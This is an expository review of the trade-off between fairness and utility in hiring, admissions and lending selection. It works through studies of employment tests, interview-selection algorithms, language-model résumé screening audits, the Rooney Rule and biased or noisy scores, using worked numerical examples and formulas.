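The first reductions in the gap lower performance only a little. An employer that accepts a 5% loss in performance can hire about half again as many Black applicants. Raising the ratio from 0.59 to 0.80 narrows the gap by 3.7 points, the same as raising it from 0.30 to 0.48, but lowers performance almost six times as much. By then the employer has dropped the cognitive test and the biodata and relies mainly on conscientiousness, which predicts performance less well.

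The four-fifths rule is hard to meet when places are scarce. At a ratio of 0.80, the groups' average combined scores differ by only about 0.14 standard deviations. If the employer had places for half the applicants, the same difference would give a ratio of about 0.89.

Choosing poor weights can lower performance more than increasing fairness does. At a ratio of 0.48, average performance is 0.74 with the best weights and 0.52 with the worst. An employer that has never compared weights may therefore be able to improve both performance and fairness.

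These calculations describe a hypothetical employer and depend on their inputs. De Corte and colleagues varied every input by up to half its value in either direction. The optimal weights usually still beat the same alternatives as before, and almost never became worse on both goals. Weights fitted to one sample can also do less well in the next. De Corte, Lievens and Sackett later examined this problem by comparing Pareto-optimal weights with fixed ones. The inputs may also need revising. According to Hudson's *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a white paper from a company that sells such assessments, a newer review led by Sackett found that most selection tools predict performance less well than psychologists had thought. If that applies to cognitive tests, dropping them would reduce utility less.

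### What it costs to ignore group membership

De Corte and colleagues apply the same weights and cut-off to everyone, as the Civil Rights Act of 1991 requires. This restriction accounts for most of the 40% loss. If the employer kept the most predictive weights and used separate cut-offs for the groups, it could select exactly 15% of each. On the same inputs, average performance would fall by less than 2%.

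In a pool of 1,000 applicants with 150 places, separate cut-offs move about 24 places between people fairly close to the cut-off and do not change the ranking within each group. New weights reorder everybody, including the 750 White applicants, using worse information.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) make a similar argument about college admissions in *Algorithmic Fairness*. They say a college that cares about fairness should change how it uses its predictions, for instance by setting different thresholds, but not how it makes them. In their empirical example, including race in the prediction could increase both efficiency and equity.

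This can happen when the same information predicts success differently in different groups. Suppose test scores are the better predictor in one group and school grades in the other. A formula that ignores race has to weigh scores and grades the same way for everyone, so it ranks applicants within each group less accurately than a formula that uses race. With the more accurate rankings, the college can admit more people from the disadvantaged group and still admit a stronger class.

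A college that wants a diverse class but can't use race may put more weight on social characteristics associated with race, and less on academic ones that predict performance. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) used data on students at several selective colleges to estimate the short-run loss from doing this instead of using race openly. They found this loss comparable to the loss from ignoring standardised test scores.

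American colleges have faced this problem since the Supreme Court banned race-based affirmative action in 2023. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) modelled admissions from 2012 to 2020 and found that the effects of race and testing policies on diversity and merit depend on how selective a college is, so estimates from selective colleges may not apply to the rest.

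### Choosing whom to interview

All these costs are measured relative to the best available selection. An employer whose current choices are poor may be able to increase utility and narrow the gap at the same time. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) presents evidence of one such employer, using records from a Fortune 500 company recruiting for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. During the test period, from January 2018 to April 2019, recruiters chose 2,275 of 39,947 applicants for interview. Utility was the share of interviewed applicants whom the company would then hire.

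They compared the recruiters with two models. The standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploration model adds a bonus for uncertainty, so an applicant with a 20% chance and a 15-point bonus would rank above one with a 25% chance and a 5-point bonus. Unusual applicants tend to get larger bonuses because the company has hired few people like them. Interviewing them improves later predictions.

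In the table, the selection rates follow from each method's share of interviews and from the 13% of applicants who were Black or Hispanic.

| Method | Share of interviews for Black and Hispanic applicants | Their selection rate | Everyone else's selection rate | Hire rate after interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 1.8% | 6.3% | 32% |
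| Exploration model | 24.3% | 10.4% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Exploration model without race, ethnicity or gender | 14.1% | 6.0% | 5.6% | Slightly below 27% |
| Standard model with quotas | 18.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% | About 10% |

Li and colleagues conclude that better algorithms can improve both representation and quality. This is right if the aim is to interview more Black and Hispanic applicants, but the exploration model has a larger gap in selection rates than the recruiters, in the opposite direction. The version without demographic data comes closest to equal rates for these two categories, and its estimated hire rate is still far above the recruiters'. However, it selects White applicants at a lower rate than any other group.

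The researchers estimated most of the models' hire rates from similar applicants who did get an interview. These estimates would overstate the models' performance if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data don't show. To check, the researchers compared strict and lenient recruiters, to whom the company had assigned applicants at random. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the candidates chosen by strict recruiters should have done better than those chosen by lenient ones, but they did not.

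A second comparison covers applicants who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. Among these, 8.5% of people with high exploration scores were hired, compared with 6.3% of those with low scores. This comparison needs weaker assumptions, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 2.9 points. The evidence that the hire rate nearly triples therefore comes mainly from the estimates based on similar applicants.

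With quotas, the hire rate falls from 32% to about 10%, but most of this drop must come from something other than the change in racial mix. The quotas changed the mix of only about a sixth of the interviews, and even if nobody in that sixth were hired, the rate should fall by only about five points. Li and colleagues attribute the rest to timing, because they applied the quotas to every batch of 100 applicants. With only five or six interviews per batch, the model had to pick about one Black or Hispanic applicant each time, however strong or weak that batch was. A quota over a whole year would probably lower the hire rate much less.

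### Language models that screen applicants

Large language models can rate a résumé against a job description without training on the employer's records. Researchers have tested them in two main ways, both of which have so far been simulations.

One way to measure the gap is to send a model pairs of equally good applications that signal different races or genders. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this with 14 models, using more than 24,000 pairs for each. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap was 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and undetectable in 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gap.

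Closing a gap of this kind doesn't lower the qualifications of those selected, since the applicants in each pair are equally qualified. But whether an audit finds a gap can depend on its set-up. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) also compared equally qualified candidates and found that the models selected women more often than men. For software engineering jobs, the models selected White candidates more often than Black candidates when allowed to decline to choose, but not when forced to pick one. An audit that forces a choice may therefore miss a gap in a system that allows ties.

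The other kind of test uses real applicants, who differ in their qualifications. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models and Match Score, a hiring model sold by their employer, Eightfold, on about 10,000 past pairings of a candidate and a job. Candidates counted as successful if they reached a stage such as an on-site interview or a job offer. Accuracy here is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would get 0.5.

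| Model | Accuracy | Lowest selection-rate ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.74 | 0.667 | 0.666 |

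These language models are now several generations old, but they are still a useful example of models that differ little in accuracy and a lot in their racial gaps. An employer choosing between o3-mini and o4-mini could have had a much smaller gap with no loss of accuracy.

The researchers removed names and other personal details from the résumés, but GPT-4o still selected 77% of Asian candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. This gap probably comes from differences in recorded skills, experience and education, so closing it could reduce utility, unlike closing a gap between equally good applicants.

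Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers don't have to choose between accuracy and fairness. In their results, Match Score beat the other models on both. But they didn't test a version without its fairness safeguards, so they can't show how much those safeguards reduce accuracy. They were also evaluating their own company's product. If recruiters had seen its scores when deciding whom to interview, the outcomes would favour it.

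The models' ratios also aren't quite comparable, because ratios tend to rise with the share selected and the models selected different shares. The researchers selected everyone at or above each model's median score, and many candidates tied at the median. Match Score therefore selected more than 60% of women and about 60% of men, while Llama 4 Maverick, another of the models, selected between 52% and 56%. None of the ratios shows what would happen if an employer interviewed only 5% of its applicants.

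### Real hiring decisions

Evidence from hiring software that employers have used covers either which groups the selected people belong to or how good they are at the job, but not both. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games instead of language models. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

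Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But in about 11% of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below four-fifths and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Black applicants submitted about a quarter of their applications to positions with adverse impact. These gaps remained even though pymetrics tried to remove them from each model. Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure how well the recommended applicants performed, so we can't tell from their data how smaller gaps would have affected performance.

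*Better Together* (2025) measured quality instead. In two experiments in real recruitment, finalists chosen with the help of reports from AI interviews passed their final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen from résumés. An employer could give up part of a gain that large to narrow the gap in selection rates between groups and still choose better finalists than it would from résumés. But using the reports may also have widened the gap, and readers could check this only if employers published selection rates by group alongside results like these.

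### Why the costs differ

The table lists the main estimates. Losses in the last column are relative to the selection with the highest utility in each study or, for the public programmes, to the unadjusted list.

| Selection | Share or number selected | Change in fairness | Source of the estimate | Loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public programmes | 500 to 10,000 | True positive rates moved towards equality | Later outcomes in past records | At most about 1 point of precision |
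| Employment tests, same rule for all | 15% | Selection-rate ratio from 0.30 to 0.48 | Model | 5% |
| Employment tests, same rule for all | 15% | Ratio from 0.30 to 0.80 | Model | 40% |
| Employment tests, separate cut-offs | 15% | Ratio from 0.30 to 1 | Calculation from the same model | Under 2% |
| Interviews, exploration model | 6% | Black and Hispanic share from 4% to 24% | Partly estimated outcomes | Hire rate from 32% to 27% |
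| Interviews, quotas in each batch | 6% | Black and Hispanic share from 4% to 19% | Partly estimated outcomes | Hire rate from 32% to 10% |

The three rows on employment tests give the clearest evidence, because they share the same pool, tests and number of places. They show that the utility lost depends heavily on the target, and even more on whether treating groups differently is banned. Both conclusions come from a model, but the estimates by Fryer and colleagues from real students are consistent with them.

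Differences between studies are harder to explain because almost everything changes at once, but we can calculate how much the overlap between groups and the number of places should matter. Suppose the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a quarter of the pool belongs to the lower-scoring group, and the scores predict equally well for everyone. Suppose also that the employer uses separate cut-offs to equalise the selection rates.

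| Distance between group averages | Share selected | Loss, as a share of the gain over a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 standard deviations | 5% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 standard deviations | 15% | 3.8% |
| 0.7 standard deviations | 50% | 4.3% |
| 1.4 standard deviations | 15% | 11.5% |

Doubling the distance between the groups triples the utility loss, while a tenfold increase in places barely changes it. So scarcity alone doesn't explain why fairness reduced utility so little in the public programmes. The number of places matters more when scores are bunched, as in the worked example, where equal selection rates reduce utility by 4% with 200 places and by 11% with 400.

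A gap in base rates has a similar effect to a gap in average scores, because the two gaps are equal when scores are calibrated. But the loss of utility can't be predicted from base rates alone, because it depends on the people near the cut-off. In the worked pool, the base rates are the same whether the employer has 200 places or 400, but the cut-off is different.

The choice of metric clearly affects how much utility is lost in the worked example's pool. It may also explain the results for the public programmes, but that is a guess until someone applies both metrics to the same records.

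The studies also define utility differently. The programmes counted people in need, De Corte and colleagues averaged job performance, and Li and colleagues counted people the company would hire, which depends on its interviewers' judgement. Job ratings could test that judgement, but Li and colleagues had them for only a few hundred people. Among them, the applicants whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating.

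## Can a fairness constraint raise utility when the scores are biased?

The scores in the worked example have so far been assumed accurate, but scores may understate one group's chances of success. Observed utility is the sum of the selected people's scores, while true utility is the number of those people who succeed. A fairness constraint can therefore lower observed utility while raising true utility.

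Suppose the scores for group B in the pool in the worked example are too low, except in B's lowest band. Members of B who score 0.8 succeed 95% of the time, and those who score 0.6 succeed 85% of the time. Group A's scores are still correct.

| Selection | Places for A and B | Observed utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scorers | 150 and 50 | 160 | 167.5 |
| Equal selection rates | 120 and 80 | 154 | 169 |
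| Equal representation | 100 and 100 | 150 | 170 |
| 100 replacements | 50 and 150 | 115 | 135 |

Equalizing selection rates appears to lose six qualified people when judged by the biased scores, but it actually gains 1.5, because each of the 30 replacements swaps someone with a true 0.8 chance of success for someone with a 0.85 chance. An employer that knew the true chances would make 50 replacements. Going beyond 50 would lower both apparent and true utility.

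A fairness constraint doesn't always raise utility when scores are biased. If B's middle band succeeded 75% of the time, its scores would still be much too low, but equal selection rates would mean selecting 1.5 fewer qualified people. Utility rises only if the scores of the next people in line are too low by more than the 0.2 that separates them from the people they replace. The error in B's top band makes no difference, because the employer selects all 50 of those people with or without the constraint.

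Studies that calculate utility from biased scores can misestimate how much a fairness constraint lowers it. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) simulated a hiring search with a bias factor of 0.7, where 1 means no bias. Demographic parity lowered utility by less than 6%, but this figure comes from the biased signals, so the true loss could be smaller, or there could be a gain.

### Reserving a place for an undervalued group

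The Rooney Rule is a constraint that employers use to counter bias. The National Football League adopted it in 2002, requiring teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. Kleinberg and Raghavan worked out when such a rule gives a hiring committee better finalists.

The model has $n$ majority candidates and $\alpha n$ minority candidates. Everyone's potential comes from the same distribution, in which a potential of at least $t$ has probability $t^{-(1+\delta)}$. When $\delta$ is small, a few candidates are far better than the rest. The committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides each minority candidate's potential by $\beta > 1$. If it would otherwise choose only majority finalists, the rule requires it to replace the lowest-ranked one with the highest-ranked minority candidate.

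The simplest case has two finalists and a committee so biased that it ranks every majority candidate first. If the best majority candidate has an expected potential of $z$, the second best has $\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}z$ and the best minority candidate has about $\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}z$. The rule therefore raises true utility when

$$\alpha > \left(\frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 1$, the rule raises the total expected potential only if there are more than 25 minority candidates for every 100 majority candidates. The pool in the worked example has 67 for every 100. In that pool, the rule replaces a finalist whose expected potential is $0.5z$ with one whose expected potential is about $0.82z$, which raises the total by 21%.

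With a finite $\beta$, the committee may have been right to leave the minority candidate out. For two finalists and a large pool, the rule raises expected utility if and only if

$$\frac{\alpha^{1/(1+\delta)}\left[1-(1+c^{-1})^{-s}\left(1+\frac{s}{1+c}\right)\right]}{s\,(1+c)^{-1-s}} > 1, \qquad s=\frac{\delta}{1+\delta},\quad c=\alpha\beta^{-(1+\delta)}.$$

The left side is the newcomer's expected potential divided by that of the finalist they replace, when the rule changes the choice. With the worked example's mix and $\delta = 1$, this ratio is 0.62 without bias, 0.81 at $\beta = 1.5$ and 0.95 at $\beta = 2$. It passes 1 at about $\beta = 2.3$, so the rule helps only if the committee values minority candidates at less than half their true potential.

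At $\beta = 2$, the newcomer is better than the person they replace slightly more than half the time, but the rule still lowers average utility. This is because the newcomer can be far worse, but can't be more than twice as good, or the committee would have chosen them without the rule.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that if the rule helps with a given number of finalists, it helps with one more. Their condition requires both groups to have the same distribution of potential. If minority candidates had less potential on average, the bias would have to be larger for the rule to help. Multiplicative bias also suits measures without an upper limit, such as citations, better than chances of success, which can't exceed 1.

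When several institutions choose from one pool, biased scores can also affect which institution a candidate gets into. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (2024) simulated 1,000 candidates and five institutions with 100 places each. The groups were close to equal in getting the institutions they preferred when constraints applied at each institution, but not when they applied only to each group's total across institutions.

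### Scores that are noisier for one group

Scores can be right on average for both groups but less precise for one of them, perhaps because the selector has less experience judging its members. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, model each score as a person's true quality plus a random error that averages zero. True quality follows the same bell curve in both groups, but the errors are larger in one.

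A selector who takes the highest scorers regardless of group will choose too many people from the group with noisier scores when selecting less than half the pool. Larger errors produce more very high scores, many of them due to luck. Emelianov and colleagues prove that demographic parity gives higher true utility than ignoring groups, except when exactly half the pool is selected, where the two give equal utility. The four-fifths rule never gives lower utility than ignoring groups.

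The result changes if the selector knows how noisy the scores are. If $\mu$ is the average quality, $\sigma_W^2$ the variance of quality and $\sigma_G^2$ the variance of the errors in group $G$, the best estimate of the quality of someone who scores $\hat w$ is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{\sigma_W^2+\sigma_G^2}(\hat w-\mu).$$

The selector should pull noisy scores towards the average. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 places. The scores are exact for 600 applicants. For the other 400, the errors have the same variance as quality, so the selector should halve each noisy score's distance from the average.

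| Selector | Selection rate, exact scores | Selection rate, noisy scores | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest scores | 16.8% | 24.8% | 1.20 |
| Equalises selection rates | 20% | 20% | 1.24 |
| Adjusts scores for noise | 23.3% | 15.1% | 1.25 |

Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average. Parity raises utility by about 3% for a selector who uses the scores unadjusted, but lowers it by about 1% for one who has already adjusted them. Calibrated scores, like the original scores in the worked pool, already include this adjustment.

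Parity may also help the majority, rather than the minority as people expect. If the selector has few records on a minority, its scores for that group are noisier, so taking the highest scores gives the minority too many places, and parity takes some away.

Emelianov and colleagues tested whether parity can raise utility, using the 2009 entrance exam results of 384,977 Indian students. They treated the real grades as true quality and added simulated errors, which were up to ten times as large for women as for men. Parity raised utility by up to about 30% when few students got in. When the errors were largest, that gain must have come largely from giving places to men instead of women whose scores had been raised by error. When the errors were about equal for men and women, parity lowered utility by around 2%, because more men than women had high grades.

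Many employers choose a shortlist first and learn more at interview. In one simulation, where 10% of applicants eventually got a place, parity at the first stage raised utility if the shortlist included fewer than about 20% of applicants or more than half. For shortlists between those sizes, it lowered utility by no more than 2%. With a longer shortlist, first-stage parity could also widen the gap in final selection rates.

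### Learning from biased records

When an employer trains a model on past decisions, the bias may be in the records rather than in the judges. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask whether a fairness constraint can help a model find the most accurate rule for the true outcomes. They assume no limit on how many people can be selected.

In their model, the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong about a share $\eta$ of people, with its mistakes spread evenly. The training records then omit some qualified members of group B and label others as unqualified. Suppose the best rule would accept nine members of B, of whom six are qualified. If two-thirds of the qualified people are missing from the records, two qualified and three unqualified people remain. A model that minimises errors on these records will therefore reject them all.

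Equal opportunity can prevent this. The missing and mislabelled people are a random sample of B's qualified members, so the best rule has the same true positive rate in the biased records as in reality and still satisfies the constraint. To satisfy it, a model that rejects all of B would also have to reject all of A, where the records are accurate and the mistakes would be obvious.

If B makes up a share $r$ of the population, a share $\beta_+$ of its qualified members and $\beta_-$ of its unqualified members remain in the records, and a share $\nu$ of the remaining qualified members have the wrong label, then equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

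$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_+(1-2\nu)-\eta\beta_-\big]>0$$

and

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_- -\eta\beta_+(1-2\nu)\big]>0.$$

The first condition stops the model from rejecting everyone, and the second stops it from accepting everyone. If B is no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both conditions hold at any level of bias that doesn't erase all of the group's successes. If B is 40% of the population, as in the worked pool, the same guarantee requires an error rate below one in six.

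Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with other remedies, including reweighting, which gives B's recorded successes more weight until they match A's share.

| Remedy | Missing people | Wrong labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions | Yes, under the conditions |
| Equalised odds | Yes, under the same conditions | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
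| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equalised odds fails because a qualified person with the wrong label counts as a false positive when the best rule accepts them. Demographic parity fails when qualified people are missing from the data. Suppose half of each group is qualified, but half of B's qualified people are missing. Only a third of B's remaining records then belong to qualified people, so a perfect rule accepts half of A's records and a third of B's, which violates the constraint.

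The verdict on demographic parity is too harsh when the labels are wrong but nobody is missing. The best rule then accepts equal shares of both groups in the records as well as in reality. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derive conditions under which demographic parity also recovers the best rule. With no missing people, these are the same as the conditions for equal opportunity, and both reduce to

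$$1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta).$$

An employer with a full list of its current applicants can also measure selection rates on that list, which avoids the problem of people missing from its old records.

Sharma and Deshpande prove that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity to recover the best rule are necessary as well as sufficient, and extend the result to mistakes that are spread unevenly. But if the same bias affects the data repeatedly, and some of B's unqualified members also go missing from it each time, equal opportunity eventually fails to recover that rule. An employer that keeps retraining a model on its own past selections could face this problem.

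The result depends on its assumptions. In the biased version of the worked pool, demographic parity raises true utility, but equal opportunity has almost no effect because the top-band selection already nearly satisfies it, with true positive rates of 40% in A and 39.6% in B. The pool violates two of Blum and Stangl's assumptions. Its true base rates are 50% and 30% instead of equal, and its bias is larger in B's middle band than in its top band instead of affecting all qualified people equally.

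### When selection changes the people selected

A constraint may also change utility later, because selection affects people's future chances. Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity can therefore harm the group it is meant to help. They plot a group's average change in credit score against the share of the group that gets a loan, and call the result an outcome curve.

In this example, 100 people from a disadvantaged group want loans. Their chances of repaying are 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, with 20 people at each level. As in Liu and colleagues' lending simulation, repayment raises a credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. The table also shows what happens if default lowers it by only 75.

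| Loans, best prospects first | Average change if default costs 150 points | Average change if default costs 75 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 | +12 |
| 40 | +12 | +18 |
| 60 | +4.5 | +18 |
| 80 | −12 | +12 |

A bank that breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment would make 20 loans. Under the first assumption, a constraint that raised the number to 40 would help the group. With 60 loans, the group's average score would still rise, but by less than without the constraint, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. With 80, the average would fall, which they call active harm. Under the second assumption, 80 loans would help the group as much as 20.

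Demographic parity is most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small. The bank loses less by lending much more to a small group than by refusing many good borrowers in a large one, so the common lending rate ends up close to the large group's. In the simulation, 18% of people were Black and 82% were White. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black borrowers' average score, but equal opportunity and simple profit maximisation did not. When a default lost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the three policies lowered the average.

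The simulation shows that harm is possible but not how common it is, because the researchers chose the score changes instead of estimating them. They also assumed that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged on average. Liu and colleagues found conditions under which equal opportunity causes harm and demographic parity doesn't, and others under which equal opportunity gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than profit maximisation would.

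Biased scores make both constraints more likely to help. A bank that underestimates a group's ability to repay makes too few loans to it, so it can increase its lending to that group by more before the extra loans do harm.

The decision maker can gain from these later effects too. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) re-evaluate selection rules from an ordinary trade-off frontier on the population each rule creates. A rule that looked efficient can then be worse on both fairness and utility than a fairer one. When fairness means reducing the losses of the worst-off group, this happens if accepting disadvantaged people at the decision maker's break-even point makes them better prospects than rejecting them would. Under Liu and colleagues' assumptions, borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying gain 30 credit-score points on average, so a bank that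 breaks even at that repayment rate would meet this condition.

When fairness means equality between the groups, the constraint may also lower the favoured group's acceptance rate. For utility to rise, the bank's later gain from the disadvantaged group then has to exceed its loss from the favoured group. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against measuring the decision maker's utility by accuracy. Accuracy can rise because people have become less qualified and so easier to reject correctly, which does not benefit them.

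*The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) studies a hiring panel that may become less biased as it sees the true quality of the minority candidates it selects. It cites some evidence that the Rooney Rule has had a positive impact, but notes that critics still expect it to lead to poorer selections.

### How would an employer know that its scores are biased?

These gains come from theorems and simulations that assume a certain kind of bias. Whether a constraint raises utility depends on the direction and size of the bias, so an employer can't justify one on grounds of utility just by saying that its scores are probably biased.

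Researchers have found evidence of bias in many settings. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) cites research finding that men earn more than women with the same qualifications, that reviews of women's fellowship applications are biased, and that female managers face stricter promotion standards. Experiments with matched applications can show that an evaluator treats equally good candidates differently, but not how often people with a given score would succeed at a particular employer.

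Kleinberg and Raghavan propose estimating $\beta$ from past hires. Suppose an employer has hired one person a year for 50 years, from pools with the same mix of applicants as the worked example, and ten of those hires were from B. Without bias, their model would predict 20. The most likely $\beta$ is about 1.6 with $\delta = 1$ and about 1.4 with $\delta = 2$. The method assumes that both groups have equal potential, so it attributes the whole shortfall to bias and could give the same estimate for an employer whose applicants from B were weaker.

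Comparing the later success of people with the same score is a better test. In the biased version of the worked pool, 95% of the people selected from B would succeed, compared with 80% of those selected from A, although all of them scored 0.8. With 50 people from B and 150 from A, the difference is more than three standard errors. But the test needs a trustworthy measure of success. If the managers who marked B down also write the performance reviews, the comparison could miss the bias, just as accurate predictions of cost hid unequal illness in the health programme.

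This test covers only the top band, but the gain from demographic parity depends on B's middle band, where nobody was selected. The employer could give 20 places to people in that band as a trial. About 17 would succeed if their true chance were 0.85. If the scores were right, only 12 would, and the employer would have about four fewer qualified people than without the trial. The trial would probably reveal a bias this large, but it couldn't show that these people are better than the members of A they replaced. Distinguishing an 85% success rate from an 80% one takes about 200 people, and B's middle band has only 50.

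An employer that knew the size of the bias could, where the law allows, correct the scores and select 170 qualified people instead of 169. Without that knowledge, the employer can't be certain whether demographic parity would raise or lower utility. Suppose it believes that the scores are either accurate or biased as in the first table. Equal selection rates would lose six qualified people in the first case and gain 1.5 in the second, so the employer would have to be more than 80% sure of the bias to expect a gain. If members of B's middle band actually succeeded 95% of the time, the gain would be 4.5 people, and the employer would need to be only 57% sure.
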